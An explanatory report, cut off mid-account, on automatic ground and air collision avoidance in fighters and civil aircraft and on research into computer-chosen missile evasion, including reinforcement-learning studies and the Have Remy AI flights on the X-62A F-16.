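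The alternative is to detect incapacity directly. This is still being researched for fighters, and the body measurements that Wang and colleagues reviewed are not ready for operational use. A detector of unconsciousness would also miss many pilots who need help, because disoriented pilots are awake. Spatial disorientation was the most common cause of the situations in which Auto GCAS had saved an aircraft, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

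Monitoring the pilot's control inputs would be easier, but the inputs are ambiguous. The stick may be still because the pilot is unconscious or because he wants to continue the dive. An unconscious pilot might also slump against the stick and seem to be flying.

The US Marine Corps makes more limited use of the pilot's response. Its older F/A-18s are due to receive ATAWS, an equivalent of Auto GCAS, during 2026. In *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*, Briggs (2026) reports that ATAWS gives visual and audible warnings first and takes over only if the pilot misses them all. The system acts on a lack of response only when its computer has already predicted a crash.

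Civil aviation has come closer to having aircraft take over because the pilot is incapacitated. Garmin's Autoland, introduced in 2019, can land some light aircraft by itself. In its first full use in a real emergency, aeronaut.media reports, the system broadcast a synthetic voice message to air traffic control, announcing "pilot incapacitated" and a landing in 19 minutes. The aircraft landed successfully, but its operator later said that both pilots had been conscious. According to the operator, the system had engaged automatically after the cabin lost pressure, and the pilots had chosen to leave it on.

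A mistake of that kind does little harm when the response is a gentle descent to a runway and the crew can cancel it. It would matter more in a fighter about to manoeuvre violently. Similar products are on the way for other aircraft. The American company Skyryse has announced an automatic landing system for helicopters, but Reed (2026) reports in *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* that the system has neither certification nor a set date.

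An F-16 pilot who realises he is disoriented can also use a single switch to command a roll to wings-level and a slight climb. Engineers first built this Pilot Activated Recovery System as a test aid, and the pilots used it in 1997. It doesn't use the terrain map, so it can right the aircraft but may not keep it clear of mountains.

### The save of May 2016

The best-documented case of Auto GCAS rescuing an unconscious pilot took place on 5 May 2016. A foreign student with the call sign Ocho was practising dogfighting over Arizona against his instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, who was flying a second F-16. TWZ's *Watch a Computer Save this G-Stricken F-16 Pilot from Certain Death* reproduces a detailed timeline that Aviation Week published with the cockpit video.

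Ocho rolled, pulled into a hard turn and passed out at about 8.3 g. The aircraft entered a steepening dive from just over 17,000 feet with its afterburner lit. After 22 seconds it was pointing almost 50 degrees below the horizon and going supersonic. O'Sullivan called "2 recover!" as his student passed 12,320 feet at 587 knots, and called again two seconds later. Auto GCAS began the recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The aircraft descended to about 4,370 feet before climbing. Its radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read as low as 2,940 feet.

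Accounts differ on how much the student contributed. He told Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, that he woke to the word "recover", was confused for a second, saw the ground approaching and pulled. Auto GCAS had already activated by then. The timeline gives the same sequence and adds that his pull briefly took the aircraft beyond the standard 5 g. Shapiro, who interviewed the instructor, describes an "essentially pilotless" F-16 that rolled upright and climbed, and mentions no pull from the student. O'Sullivan could not tell at the time who was flying, and found out from the head-up display recording after landing. Shapiro also writes that the student had tunnel vision, whereas in Thuloweit's article Ocho recalled no warning signs that day.

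The recording shows fairly clearly that the computer acted first and the student then helped. It cannot show whether he would have survived without the computer. He needed about a second to overcome his confusion, and Auto GCAS normally takes over with less time than that left before recovery becomes impossible.

The system has to leave enough height for the pull-out, so it doesn't simply count down to impact. If the ground below was at about 1,430 feet (4,370 minus 2,940), the F-16 was some 7,330 feet above it when the recovery began, and roughly eight or nine seconds from impact at that speed and angle. The aircraft lost 4,390 feet while pulling out, even with the student's help. A fixed minimum height wouldn't work either, because the height a fighter needs depends on its speed and dive angle.

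The final clearance of 2,940 feet is larger than a last-moment recovery would suggest, partly because of the student's extra pull. Air Force Magazine reports that the first pilot saved by Auto GCAS, in November 2014, pulled 7 g and levelled off roughly 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone. Higher ground within the scanned area may explain the rest of Ocho's clearance, since the computer aims to clear the highest terrain in each band.

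### The record so far

In the most recent count, from 2 December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm credited Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. She gave the figures when announcing that Israel's F-16s would receive the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026).

The total has hardly changed in recent years. Ocho's rescue was the fourth, and AFRL had counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by the time of a save in July 2020. The Aviationist reports that the Air Force was already claiming 12 saved F-16s in 2022, along with three F-22s, which use a simpler version of the system. Either no F-16 pilot has needed rescuing since then, or the published figure is out of date.

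All these counts come from the system's makers and users, and counting a save requires judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. But the total is plausible given earlier losses. Suplisson cites 17 F-16s lost between 2000 and 2013 in crashes that Auto GCAS could have prevented, or about 1.2 a year. Twelve saves between late 2014 and 2022 come to about 1.5 a year, although the number of aircraft with the system changed over that time.

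Shapiro reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure over 103 test flights before it entered service. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions of this type.

### Limits and override

A conscious pilot has final authority and can pull harder than the computer, override the recovery or disable the system. The system can protect an unconscious pilot only if he left it on.

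Auto GCAS also depends on accurate navigation. If the position data degrade too far, a monitoring function puts the system on standby, because a recovery based on the wrong part of the map might fly the aircraft into a hill. In canyons, the scan can register the wall as ground straight ahead, which in early tests kept pilots from flying as low as they wanted. According to Suplisson, the software scans a narrower strip when it detects deliberate low flying, which reduces nuisance activations but gives less protection.

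The recovery is a single manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls level and pulls up. This works well in a fighter, which can climb over most obstacles. A heavy transport may have to turn to avoid a mountain instead, and Suplisson's research was on how to compute such turns.

Older aircraft may be unable to use the software. Early F-16s have analogue flight control computers, so engineers must first add digital processors. Taiwan lost an upgraded F-16 of this kind at sea in January 2026, and its air force then wrote to ask the US Air Force chief of staff to speed up work on Auto GCAS. The newspaper 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that testers received new flight software in July, but the completion date has slipped from 2026 to 2028.

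The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019. The F-22 uses the automatic recovery with a preset minimum altitude instead of a terrain scan, which is simpler but doesn't account for hills. The Marine Corps' ATAWS for the older F/A-18 passed 177 test points between 2023 and 2025. It can pull the aircraft up but can't add or cut power, because the throttles are manual.

Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will begin installing automatic ground collision avoidance on the newer Super Hornet and its electronic warfare variant, the Growler. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) describes the years of pressure from pilots and Congress that preceded this. The Navy has conceded that the technology could have prevented several fatal crashes over two decades.

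### Avoiding other aircraft

Another aircraft is harder to avoid than the ground because it moves and has its own pilot. AFRL and Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, or Auto ACAS, for mock dogfights, since most mid-air collisions between US Air Force fighters happen in training. Turner, Lehmann and colleagues describe how it works in *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft* (2012). Training rules usually forbid pilots to come within 500 feet of each other. To avoid nuisance activations, the system must activate only if the aircraft would otherwise pass closer than that, while leaving a margin for its own errors.

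It can choose from nine manoeuvres:

- Seven combine a 5 g pull with a change in bank angle of 0, 30, 60 or 90 degrees, to the left or right.
- One pushes the nose down at −0.5 g without changing the bank angle.
- One holds the current bank and g, so that the pilot cannot turn a near miss into a collision.

The software narrows the possible maneuvers to three that suit the encounter. For example, if two aircraft meet nearly head-on, it rejects left turns so that both turn right.

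The aircraft then coordinate over a data link, using a pod that F-16s often carry in training. Each aircraft broadcasts a few points along its three possible paths for the next 4.5 seconds. Each computer scores every combination of paths by how far apart the aircraft would stay. Four aircraft with three paths each have 81 possible combinations. Because the computers calculate separately, they cross-check the result before any aircraft manoeuvres. They also review the choice only at intervals, because transmission delays could otherwise leave two aircraft following different plans.

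The software surrounds each predicted path with a cone that represents its uncertainty, and the aircraft manoeuvre when two cones touch. If the cones already overlap, the system does not act, in case the computers have chosen a bad combination of manoeuvres. Most manoeuvres last two or three seconds, and the system returns control to the pilot within 4.5 seconds. It also stays inactive in close formation, where pilots fly near each other on purpose.

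An aircraft with both systems must reconcile them, since an automatic pull-up could steer it into another aircraft and an automatic dodge could steer it into the ground. The combined version, Auto ICAS, ranks conflicting commands and checks each escape against both dangers. AFRL reports that it performed well in flight tests in 2017 but has not entered service because it lacks a suitable data link, which must be fast and encrypted. The laboratory planned tests on the F-35 for the summer of 2022 and expected the same obstacle there. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) still describes the combined system as under development and names no fleet that uses it.

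### What does not carry over to missiles

Auto GCAS can calculate how much time is left to react because it has a map of the ground. Missiles have to be detected by sensors, and some fighters lack the ones needed. Even a working sensor may give the missile's direction but not its distance, which a computer needs to calculate how many seconds remain.

A missile's path is also harder to predict than the ground's position because the missile turns to follow the aircraft. Auto ACAS shows how much harder prediction becomes when the other object can manoeuvre. If the other aircraft shares its planned path, the system can use that. Otherwise, Turner and colleagues have to extrapolate from the aircraft's speed and, if available, its acceleration, and they allow for extra uncertainty because the pilot's intentions are unknown. A missile will not transmit its planned path, which depends on what the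 fighter does next. To compare possible escapes, a computer would have to predict the missile's reaction to each one, perhaps without data on what type of missile it is.

Missile evasion also has no single standard manoeuvre equivalent to the 5 g pull-up. The best turn depends on the missile's direction and remaining energy, and it may take the aircraft down towards the terrain. An automatic evasion system would therefore need ground collision avoidance running at the same time, and would have to resolve conflicts between the two sets of commands, as Auto ICAS must.

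A pilot's failure to respond is also harder to interpret when the threat is a missile rather than the ground. A pilot who keeps diving with less than a second left to pull up has almost certainly lost control of the situation, but a pilot who ignores a missile warning may have good reason to. The computer therefore cannot assume, as it can near the ground, that any alert pilot would have acted by now.

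Auto GCAS loses little by waiting, because a late recovery is as good as an early one if it clears the ground. Against a missile, delay can remove the best options. A fighter that turns away 20 seconds before impact may stay out of reach until the missile runs out of energy, but one that starts with two seconds left cannot, and chaff or a towed decoy may no longer have time to work. A hard turn at the last moment defeats some missiles, but it might be the only option left to a computer that held off until an alert pilot would certainly have acted.

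## How does a manoeuvre defeat a missile, and how can a computer choose one?

A missile has to reach the place where an aircraft will be, and a manoeuvre defeats it by changing that place faster than the missile can correct its course. Most missiles steer by the same simple rule, so engineers can work out which turns are hardest to counter and when to make them. Getting a computer to fly the right turn with only a rough estimate of the missile's position is harder.

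### The rule that missiles follow

Sailors know that if another ship's bearing stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two ships will collide. Proportional navigation puts this fact to use. The missile measures how fast the line of sight, the straight line between it and the aircraft, is rotating. It then turns in proportion to that rate, which tends to stop the rotation and put the missile on a collision course:

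commanded acceleration = N × closing speed × line-of-sight rotation rate

- N, the navigation constant, is a number chosen by the missile's designers that sets how strongly it reacts. Niu and colleagues used values from 3 to 5.
- The closing speed is how fast the distance between missile and aircraft shrinks, in metres per second.
- The line-of-sight rotation rate is in radians per second (one radian is about 57 degrees).
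- The commanded acceleration is the sideways acceleration the missile tries to produce, in metres per second squared. Dividing it by 9.81 gives the figure in g.

Suppose N is 4, the closing speed is 1,300 m/s and the aircraft is moving across the line of sight at 100 m/s. At a distance of 10 km, the line of sight rotates at 0.01 radians per second, and the rule requires a turn of about 5 g. At 1 km, the same sideways motion rotates the line of sight ten times as fast, and the rule requires 53 g. The missiles in Niu's simulations could pull 40 to 50 g, so they could easily correct for this motion at 10 km but not at 1 km.

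A working missile will have cancelled most of that sideways motion long before it gets that close, so the aircraft has to create more near the end. In tests by Niu and colleagues, manoeuvres made while the missile was far away hardly changed its path, and hard turns were less effective beyond about 12 km.

### Draining the missile's energy

At long range the aircraft can try to make the missile run out of speed. The missile slows down once its motor burns out, and it loses speed faster when it turns or flies through denser air. Drag at a given speed rises in proportion to air density, and the air at an altitude of 3 km is about 2.2 times as dense as at 10 km. A fighter that dives and flies directly away therefore makes the missile fly further and lose more speed over each kilometre.

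Software has found this tactic through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for good outcomes. In *BVR Gym*, Scukins and colleagues trained an agent to fly a simulated F-16 against missiles fired from 40 to 80 km away. The only reward came at the end of each run and equalled the missile's closest distance to the aircraft, or zero for a hit. The throttle stayed at maximum, so the agent chose only a heading and an altitude.

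After about a day of training on a desktop computer, the agent had learned to descend into denser air and fly away from the launch point. Pilots practise the same tactic, so the method can find a sensible manoeuvre, but the experiment doesn't show that its choice is better than a pilot's. The distances also depend on a missile model that Scukins and colleagues built from public estimates, because the performance of real missiles is secret.

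Running away works only if the missile was fired from far enough away. In *PoKER*, a model for estimating how likely an air-to-air missile is to destroy its target, Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2025) distinguish a missile's maximum range against a passive target from its no-escape zone, the shorter range within which it should hit unless the target takes specific defensive action. Between these two ranges, the outcome depends on what the target does and how soon. *PoKER* therefore includes the pilot's reaction delay, and in one example run the target flies straight on for the first few seconds. If the pilot never reacts, the target stays passive for the whole attack, and a missile fired from beyond its no-escape zone can hit an aircraft that a prompt turn would have saved.

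A slower missile is also easier to dodge. The sideways force its body and fins can generate is proportional to the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the force to about a quarter. A missile that can turn at 40 g at 1,000 m/s can turn at only about 10 g at 500 m/s in air of the same density.

### Turning at the last moment

At short range there is no time to drain the missile's energy, and the aircraft has to out-turn it. The radius of a level turn is:

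radius = V² / (g√(n² − 1))

V is the speed, g is 9.81 m/s² and n is the load factor, the number of g the aircraft pulls. The square root appears because part of the lift holds the aircraft up and the rest turns it. Dividing the speed by the radius gives the turn rate.

| | Speed | Load factor | Turn radius | Turn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter | 300 m/s | 9 g | 1.0 km | 17° per second |
| Slower fighter | 230 m/s | 9 g | 0.6 km | 22° per second |
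| Missile | 1,000 m/s | 40 g | 2.5 km | 22° per second |
| Missile at half speed | 500 m/s | 10 g | 2.6 km | 11° per second |

The fighter at 300 m/s turns in well under half the missile's radius, but it could turn inside the missile only if the missile had to follow it around the circle. The missile only has to meet the fighter at one point on that circle. The missile also turns through more degrees each second (22.5 against 16.8), so it can swing onto a new collision course faster than the fighter changes heading, and it has more than four times the fighter's sideways acceleration.

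A second form of the guidance rule shows how much of that acceleration the missile needs. Mudrik and Oshman (2025), in *Bang-Bang Evasion*, express it in terms of the predicted miss, which is how far the missile would pass from the aircraft if the missile stopped steering and the aircraft held its course:

commanded acceleration = N × predicted miss / (time left)²

If the aircraft holds a steady turn and the missile responds instantly, the solution to this equation is that the missile's acceleration settles at N/(N − 2) times the aircraft's. Against a 9 g turn, that is 27 g when N is 3 and 15 g when N is 5. A missile capable of 40 g can therefore easily follow the turn until it intercepts the aircraft. Once it has slowed to half speed, it can pull only 10 g, which is too little in either case.

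Real missiles take time to respond because they have to filter noise out of the seeker's measurements, then move their fins and swing round. They cannot correct for the aircraft's movements until this delay has passed. A fighter accelerating sideways at 9 g moves about 11 metres in half a second. If a missile could not react at all in its last half second, and its warhead was lethal within 10 metres (Niu's assumption), that would be just enough for the aircraft to survive.

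The timing has to be accurate to a fraction of a second. If the turn begins 0.3 seconds before impact, the fighter moves only 4 metres. If it begins three seconds before, the fighter moves about 400 metres, but the missile has time to detect the turn and could move more than four times as far. Reversing a turn near the end helps because it makes the missile's latest correction wrong, but the pilot or computer has to allow for the fighter needing to roll before it can pull in a new direction.

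A computer is better suited than a person to timing of this kind, provided that it knows how long is left.

### Four ways to choose

Designers have four main ways to give a computer an evasive manoeuvre.

| Method | What it needs to know | What it computes | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed manoeuvre | The missile's rough direction and when to start | Very little, because the turn is stored in advance | The stored turn may suit the situation badly or start at the wrong time |
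| Optimal control | The missile's guidance rule, motion and likely time of arrival | The best response to that rule | The missile may behave differently from the model |
| Differential game | What both the aircraft and the missile are able to do | The best response to a missile that also steers as well as possible | It needs heavy computing and may be too cautious against a simpler missile |
| Reinforcement learning | In flight, the same kinds of data as in training | Beforehand, a policy from many simulated attacks; in flight, only that policy's output | It may fail in situations that the simulator omitted or modelled badly |

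### Fixed manoeuvres

Fighter pilots learn a set of standard evasive manoeuvres. *Evaluation of Fighter Evasive Maneuvers Against Proportional Navigation Missiles* (Akdağ, 2005), a Turkish Naval Academy thesis, describes several. A break turn is a tight, steeply banked turn, and a series of them in alternating directions makes a horizontal S. In a barrel roll, the aircraft flies a corkscrew path, which forces the missile to correct in three dimensions. In a split-S, the aircraft rolls upside down and pulls through half a loop, coming out lower and heading the other way.

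Pilots combine these methods. Akdağ describes turning until the missile is off one wingtip, which forces it into hard turns that slow it down. The pilot then drops chaff and breaks away before the missile is close enough for its proximity fuse to detonate the warhead. If it is too late to break away, the pilot uses an unpredictable mix of hard turns and rolls.

An aircraft's turn rate also depends on its speed. It turns fastest at its corner speed, the lowest speed at which it can pull its maximum g, which Akdağ puts at 400 to 500 knots for fighters. That explains why the fighter at 230 m/s (about 450 knots) in the earlier table turns faster than the one at 300 m/s. But in a hard turn at medium altitude, a fighter loses speed faster than its engine can restore it, so it can't stay at its corner speed for long while pulling maximum g.

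A stored manoeuvre is the easiest to automate, because the computer only has to choose its direction and when to start it, and engineers can test the whole manoeuvre in advance. Auto GCAS works this way, but no single manoeuvre suits every missile attack. Akdağ reports that Imado and Uehara showed in 1996 that even the barrel roll, which has a good reputation among pilots, is not the best escape in general, by comparing it with the ideal three-dimensional escape they had computed.

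### Optimal control and differential games

Optimal control treats evasion as the mathematical problem of finding the sequence of turns that leaves the largest miss distance. If the missile follows a known rule, the computer can predict its response to any turn and search for that sequence. Earlier research showed that, with perfect information, the best sequence is "bang-bang", meaning that the aircraft always turns as hard as it can and switches direction at certain moments.

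Mudrik and Oshman proved that the best command is still full left or full right when the aircraft has only noisy estimates of the missile's motion and arrival time. Their proof plots the squared miss distance against how hard the aircraft turns at a given moment. This curve bends upwards, so its highest point over any interval lies at one end, and no gentler turn can do better. The proof assumes that the paths of the aircraft and missile lie in one plane and stray only a little from the original line of sight.

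This still leaves too many sequences to check, because three seconds divided into steps of a hundredth of a second gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations of left and right. Mudrik and Oshman's practical method decides only the current step. It scores full left and full right by the miss distance each should produce, treating all later turns as random, and then repeats the comparison at the next step.

They tested it in 10,000 simulated attacks lasting about three seconds each. The aircraft could pull 9 g and the missile 27 g, with N set to 3 and a closing speed of 400 m/s. The kill rates in the table are for a warhead assumed to be lethal within 1 metre.

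| Evasion strategy | Average miss | Share of attacks that kill the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Computed reversals | 2.55 m | about 20% |
| Reversals at random times | 1.75 m | about 40% |
| Smooth weaving | 0.51 m | about 90% |
| Smooth random turns | 0.40 m | about 90% |

The top two strategies both turned at full force throughout and differed only in when they reversed, so better timing halved the kill rate. This is the clearest evidence among these studies that timing itself matters.

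The survival figures are much less reliable. In 95% of the runs with computed reversals, the missile passed within 5.98 metres. If the warhead were lethal within 10 metres, as Niu and colleagues assume, nearly all of those escapes would be kills. The simulated aircraft could also switch from 9 g one way to 9 g the other without taking time to roll. However, the missile had access to every turn command, which put the aircraft at a disadvantage.

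A differential game also lets the missile choose its best response. *Escape Regions of the Active Target Defense Differential Game* (2015) extends earlier work by the same researchers, which used optimal control against an attacking missile that follows a fixed rule. In the 2015 game, the missile instead steers to end up as close to the aircraft as possible. The solution gives an escape region, a set of starting positions from which the aircraft, helped in this case by a defending missile, is certain to survive if it plays correctly. This guarantee is more useful than an average success rate, but it holds only for the simplified vehicles in the model.

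Games are also slow to solve. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance Design for Escape Flight Vehicle*, reject them for a vehicle with limited computing power and train a neural network instead. Most of the computation happens before the flight, so the trained network can respond quickly. The vehicle, which is not a fighter, must stay more than 30 metres from its pursuer while keeping as much speed as possible. This goal would also suit a fighter, which might need that speed against the next missile. The method assumes that each side can accurately observe the other's position and velocity.

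### Reinforcement learning in a simulated F-16

Niu and colleagues published one of the most detailed tests of learned evasion at short range. They trained three policies, each for a different stage of the attack, to fly an F-16 in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator. They measure the missile's angle from the aircraft's tail, so a missile directly behind is at 0 degrees and one directly ahead is at 180.

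| Situation | Policy in control | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Missile more than 8 km away and over 30° from the tail | Large azimuth | Turns away from the missile and gains speed |
| Missile more than 8 km away and within 30° of the tail | Small azimuth | Flies away, roughly level, and gains speed |
| Missile within 8 km | Short distance | Makes hard turns to force a miss |

The short-distance policy was trained in two steps. It first learned to hold a steep turn at 85 degrees of bank without losing too much height. It then received an extra reward for making the line of sight rotate faster in the direction that helps the aircraft. The missile's guidance rule uses this rotation rate, so faster rotation forces the missile to turn harder.

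The 8 km threshold came from testing. The short-distance policy did best when the missile started 8 to 9 km away and worse when it started farther out, even though extra distance should help. Niu and colleagues traced the problem to the aircraft's bank angle. An aircraft that began its hard turn at 12 km was already banked at about 85 degrees when the missile reached 8 km, and its chances from there were considerably worse than if its wings had been level. The team therefore trained the large-azimuth policy to level the wings once the missile came within 8.5 km.

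The test conditions covered a wide range:

- The aircraft started at 280 to 470 m/s and at a height of 3 to 9 km.
- The missile came from any horizontal direction, and the aircraft detected it 5 to 15 km away.
- The missile flew at a constant speed between 800 and 1,400 m/s and could turn at up to 40 to 50 g.
- It followed proportional navigation with N between 3 and 5, and killed the aircraft if it came within 10 metres.
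- Each attack lasted at most 25 seconds.

Niu and colleagues compared their strategy with two others in the same scenarios, running 20 tests for every combination of speeds, distance and direction. That comes to about 72,000 attacks per strategy, based on the intervals they list.

| Strategy | Attacks survived | Average peak acceleration of the missile |
|---|---|---|
| Three policies | 80.89% | 44.92 g |
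| Earlier learned strategy | 34.14% | 27.46 g |
| Continuous steep turn | 3.34% | 16.27 g |

When the aircraft detected the missile more than 8 km away, it survived 85.06% of attacks using the three policies. If the tests were spread evenly over distance, as the method implies, the survival rate for detection between 5 and 8 km was about 71%.

The team also tried a missile with augmented proportional navigation, which adds a term for the aircraft's sideways acceleration and so reacts sooner to a turn. The policies had never trained against it, but the aircraft still survived 75.63% of attacks. This suggests the policies had not simply learned to exploit one guidance rule, though the two rules are closely related.

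The steep turn's poor result fits the earlier calculation that a missile needs only 15 to 27 g to follow a steady 9 g turn. The missile's high peak against the three policies is harder to interpret. The line of sight rotates extremely fast whenever a missile passes close to its target, so the peak may be partly a result of the miss rather than its cause.

Neither comparison was especially demanding. One was with an aircraft that kept turning in a circle from the moment of detection, which follows little of the advice in Akdağ's thesis. The other was with an earlier learned strategy from a two-dimensional study of high-speed drones. In the example that Niu and colleagues show, that strategy pulled less than 6 g because its rewards discouraged high loads. No human pilot flew the same scenarios, so the results don't show whether the software is better than a trained pilot.

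The time limit may also have helped. Niu and colleagues chose 25 seconds to represent the missile's working life, so an aircraft still ahead of the missile by then presumably counted as having survived. An 800 m/s missile would take 33 seconds to catch an aircraft 15 km ahead that was already flying away at 350 m/s, so that aircraft would survive without any skill. Some of the 80.89% may therefore come from flying away until time ran out, which an aircraft flying in circles could not do.

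### Knowing where the missile is

The most important assumption in Niu's study is that the aircraft knows the missile's position and velocity. At each step, the policies receive six numbers describing the aircraft's motion and attitude, and six giving the missile's position and velocity relative to the aircraft. Niu and colleagues say only that the aircraft can observe or estimate these "with advanced devices", and they add no measurement errors.

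A real fighter may have only the missile's direction. The switching rule depends on distance, so the computer could not choose a policy without a range measurement. A missile warning radar like the Typhoon's could supply distance and speed, but with errors that the policies have never been exposed to. The 80.89% figure therefore applies to an aircraft with perfect tracking, and the study does not show how fast it would fall as tracking got worse.

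To get the most performance from the simulated F-16, Niu and colleagues also had the software move its control surfaces directly, without the flight controller that would normally limit it. But holding a level turn at 85 degrees of bank takes about 11.5 g (1 divided by the cosine of 85 degrees), and a real F-16 is limited to 9 g. The simulated aircraft was probably either losing height in its steep turns or pulling harder than a real one could. Some of these manoeuvres might be impossible in a real fighter, and others might injure the pilot.

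Some of the simulation's simplifications favour the missile. The missile never slows down, which Niu and colleagues meant to represent newer missiles that fire their motor twice. The aircraft therefore can't drain the missile's energy, and it has no flares, chaff or jamming. A real fighter using all these defences might do better than the simulation suggests.

### Several missiles at once

A turn that defeats one missile may expose the aircraft to another. In *BVR Gym*, an agent learned to evade two missiles fired at the same time from different places, though by a smaller distance than when it faced only one. Training a new agent for every possible number and arrangement of missiles would be impractical.

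Scukins, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Based Situation Awareness for Multiple Missiles Evasion*, found a way around this. They defined eight evasive manoeuvres, one for each main compass direction, all of which include a descent. For each manoeuvre they simulated 50,000 attacks by a single missile and trained a neural network to predict how far the missile would miss. In flight, the software makes this prediction for every missile and every direction, and then picks the direction whose worst case is best:

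safest direction = the one with the largest value of (smallest predicted miss among all the missiles)

For example, if flying south is expected to make three missiles miss by 9, 6 and 3 km, south scores 3 km, the smallest of the three distances. If flying east is expected to make them miss by 12, 10 and 1 km, east scores only 1 km, even though two of the missiles would miss by more than they would if the aircraft flew south.

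The team demonstrated this on three scenarios, so the results are illustrations and not success rates:

- **Three missiles:** The software rated south as safest, and the aircraft escaped that way. It also rated east as fairly safe, which might have suited a mission that needed to keep the enemy in radar view.
- **Four missiles from close range:** The software predicted a hit in every direction, and a missile struck the aircraft 34 seconds after launch. Scukins and colleagues suggest that the operator of such an aircraft might fire all its remaining weapons or hope that jamming, chaff or flares would work.
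- **Six missiles from very long range:** The aircraft began outside the 40 to 80 km range used in training, and the network was overconfident. The aircraft flew 50 km north before the estimates showed that north was dangerous. It then turned south and south-west and escaped all six.

In the last scenario, the network gave a confident answer to a question outside its training, and nothing in the answer revealed this. This is a danger in automatic use, so a computer flying for an unconscious pilot would need a separate check that the situation resembles the ones it trained on.

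The method needs less information than Niu's because it uses estimates of where and when each missile was launched, rather than the missile's current position. It does assume good knowledge of the type of missile, and if the real one performs better than expected, the predicted miss distances will be too large. Scukins and colleagues also tested how small errors in the launch estimates, such as 100 metres in distance and one second in time, affect the predictions. An operator could then ask for a miss distance that the aircraft would exceed with 90% certainty.

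The software took 0.178 seconds to assess six missiles on an ordinary desktop processor, just within the 0.2 seconds that Randleff allows a defensive computer. Missiles fired from these distances usually leave far more time than that.

Scukins and colleagues designed it to advise the operator of an unmanned aircraft. It displays the directions as a ring of coloured segments, and the operator weighs the danger against the mission. If it were connected to the autopilot of a fighter whose pilot was not responding, someone would have to decide beforehand how to weigh the two. Always taking the safest direction is an obvious choice for an unconscious pilot, but it could wrongly abandon the mission if the pilot was awake and had accepted the risk.

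### How much depends on the simulator

Some of these findings hold across different models. The advantage of diving and running at long range follows from basic physics, and pilots and software both arrived at it. A mathematical proof and simulations both support hard turning with well-timed reversals. The percentages are much less consistent, because they change with the warhead's lethal radius, the missile's speed and response, and the quality of the tracking data.

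Researchers also find it hard to check one another's figures. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, report that they could not compare their air combat agents directly with earlier ones because most of those run on closed simulators. Their agents flew only in a horizontal plane, against opponents that never adapted, so they may have learned tactics that work only against a predictable enemy. The team had not yet tested the software on real flight hardware.

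Their work, though not about evasion, suggests a cautious way to use learned software in a fighter. The trained policy controlled only the aircraft's attacking behaviour. Hand-written rules that engineers can inspect still handled collision avoidance and reactions to threats, and could override the policy when needed. For missile defence, a designer could instead let a learned policy choose the turn while fixed rules limit the g, keep the aircraft clear of the ground and revert to a stored manoeuvre when the missile data are poor. The system would still need a reliable way to detect that the data had become poor.

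## Has a computer flown a real fighter through a missile evasion?

Yes, but the missile existed only in software. In autumn 2025, AI agents flew a modified F-16 through evasive manoeuvres over Edwards Air Force Base in California while the two people on board did not touch the controls. The US Air Force funded the project, called Have Remy. Students graduating from its Test Pilot School ran the project with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division.

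The most detailed account comes from Aerospace America, which interviewed participants in the project. They wanted a dependable way to train and evaluate combat software, and used missile evasion as the test case. The project therefore provides better evidence about the training method than about how many missiles a fighter could escape.

### The aircraft and its earlier agents

The aircraft was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 whose computers can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Outside software can also fly it. In tests by Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026), a Lockheed Martin module sent flight data to the outside program and converted the program's commands, such as a demand for a certain g, into a form the aircraft's control system accepts. Lower layers of software then calculated how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder.

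AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, making 12 flights in 16 days. According to The Aviationist, agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range. Others, from a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, practised dogfighting against simulated aircraft. In September 2023 a DARPA agent flew against a real F-16 flown by a human. Svan (2026) dates that dogfight to April 2024, which is when the Air Force made it public.

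The agent had a large advantage in that dogfight. TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'* explains that the two aircraft exchanged data the whole time, so the agent didn't have to find its opponent. An agent evading a missile would have to find the missile without such data.

### From dozens of agents to five

For Have Remy, Lockheed Martin began with dozens of agents and ran them through simplified missile attacks whose conditions varied randomly between runs. Engineers often use this method to prepare software for the real world. Every simulator differs slightly from the real aircraft, and an agent trained on a single version may come to depend on that version's errors. Engineers can vary the aircraft's weight or the delay in its controls, for example, and an agent that handles the whole range is more likely to handle the real values.

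First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, described this to Aerospace America as a hope. It works only if the real conditions fall within the range the engineers chose. The neural network that Scukins and colleagues built to advise on several missiles at once became overconfident when an attack started from farther away than any in its training.

Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that the training used billions of simulated missions and that the students shaped the training in hours. Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles* attributes that speed to a switch from ordinary processors to graphics chips, which let engineers run overnight what would once have taken years.

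The best agents advanced through increasingly realistic simulations. In the last, the students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to experience in flight. At least five agents later flew the aircraft.

### One test run

Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, described the procedure to Aerospace America. The students loaded the agents onto a tablet and connected it to the X-62A. The crew took off by hand, then chose a scenario and an agent on the tablet and pressed "go".

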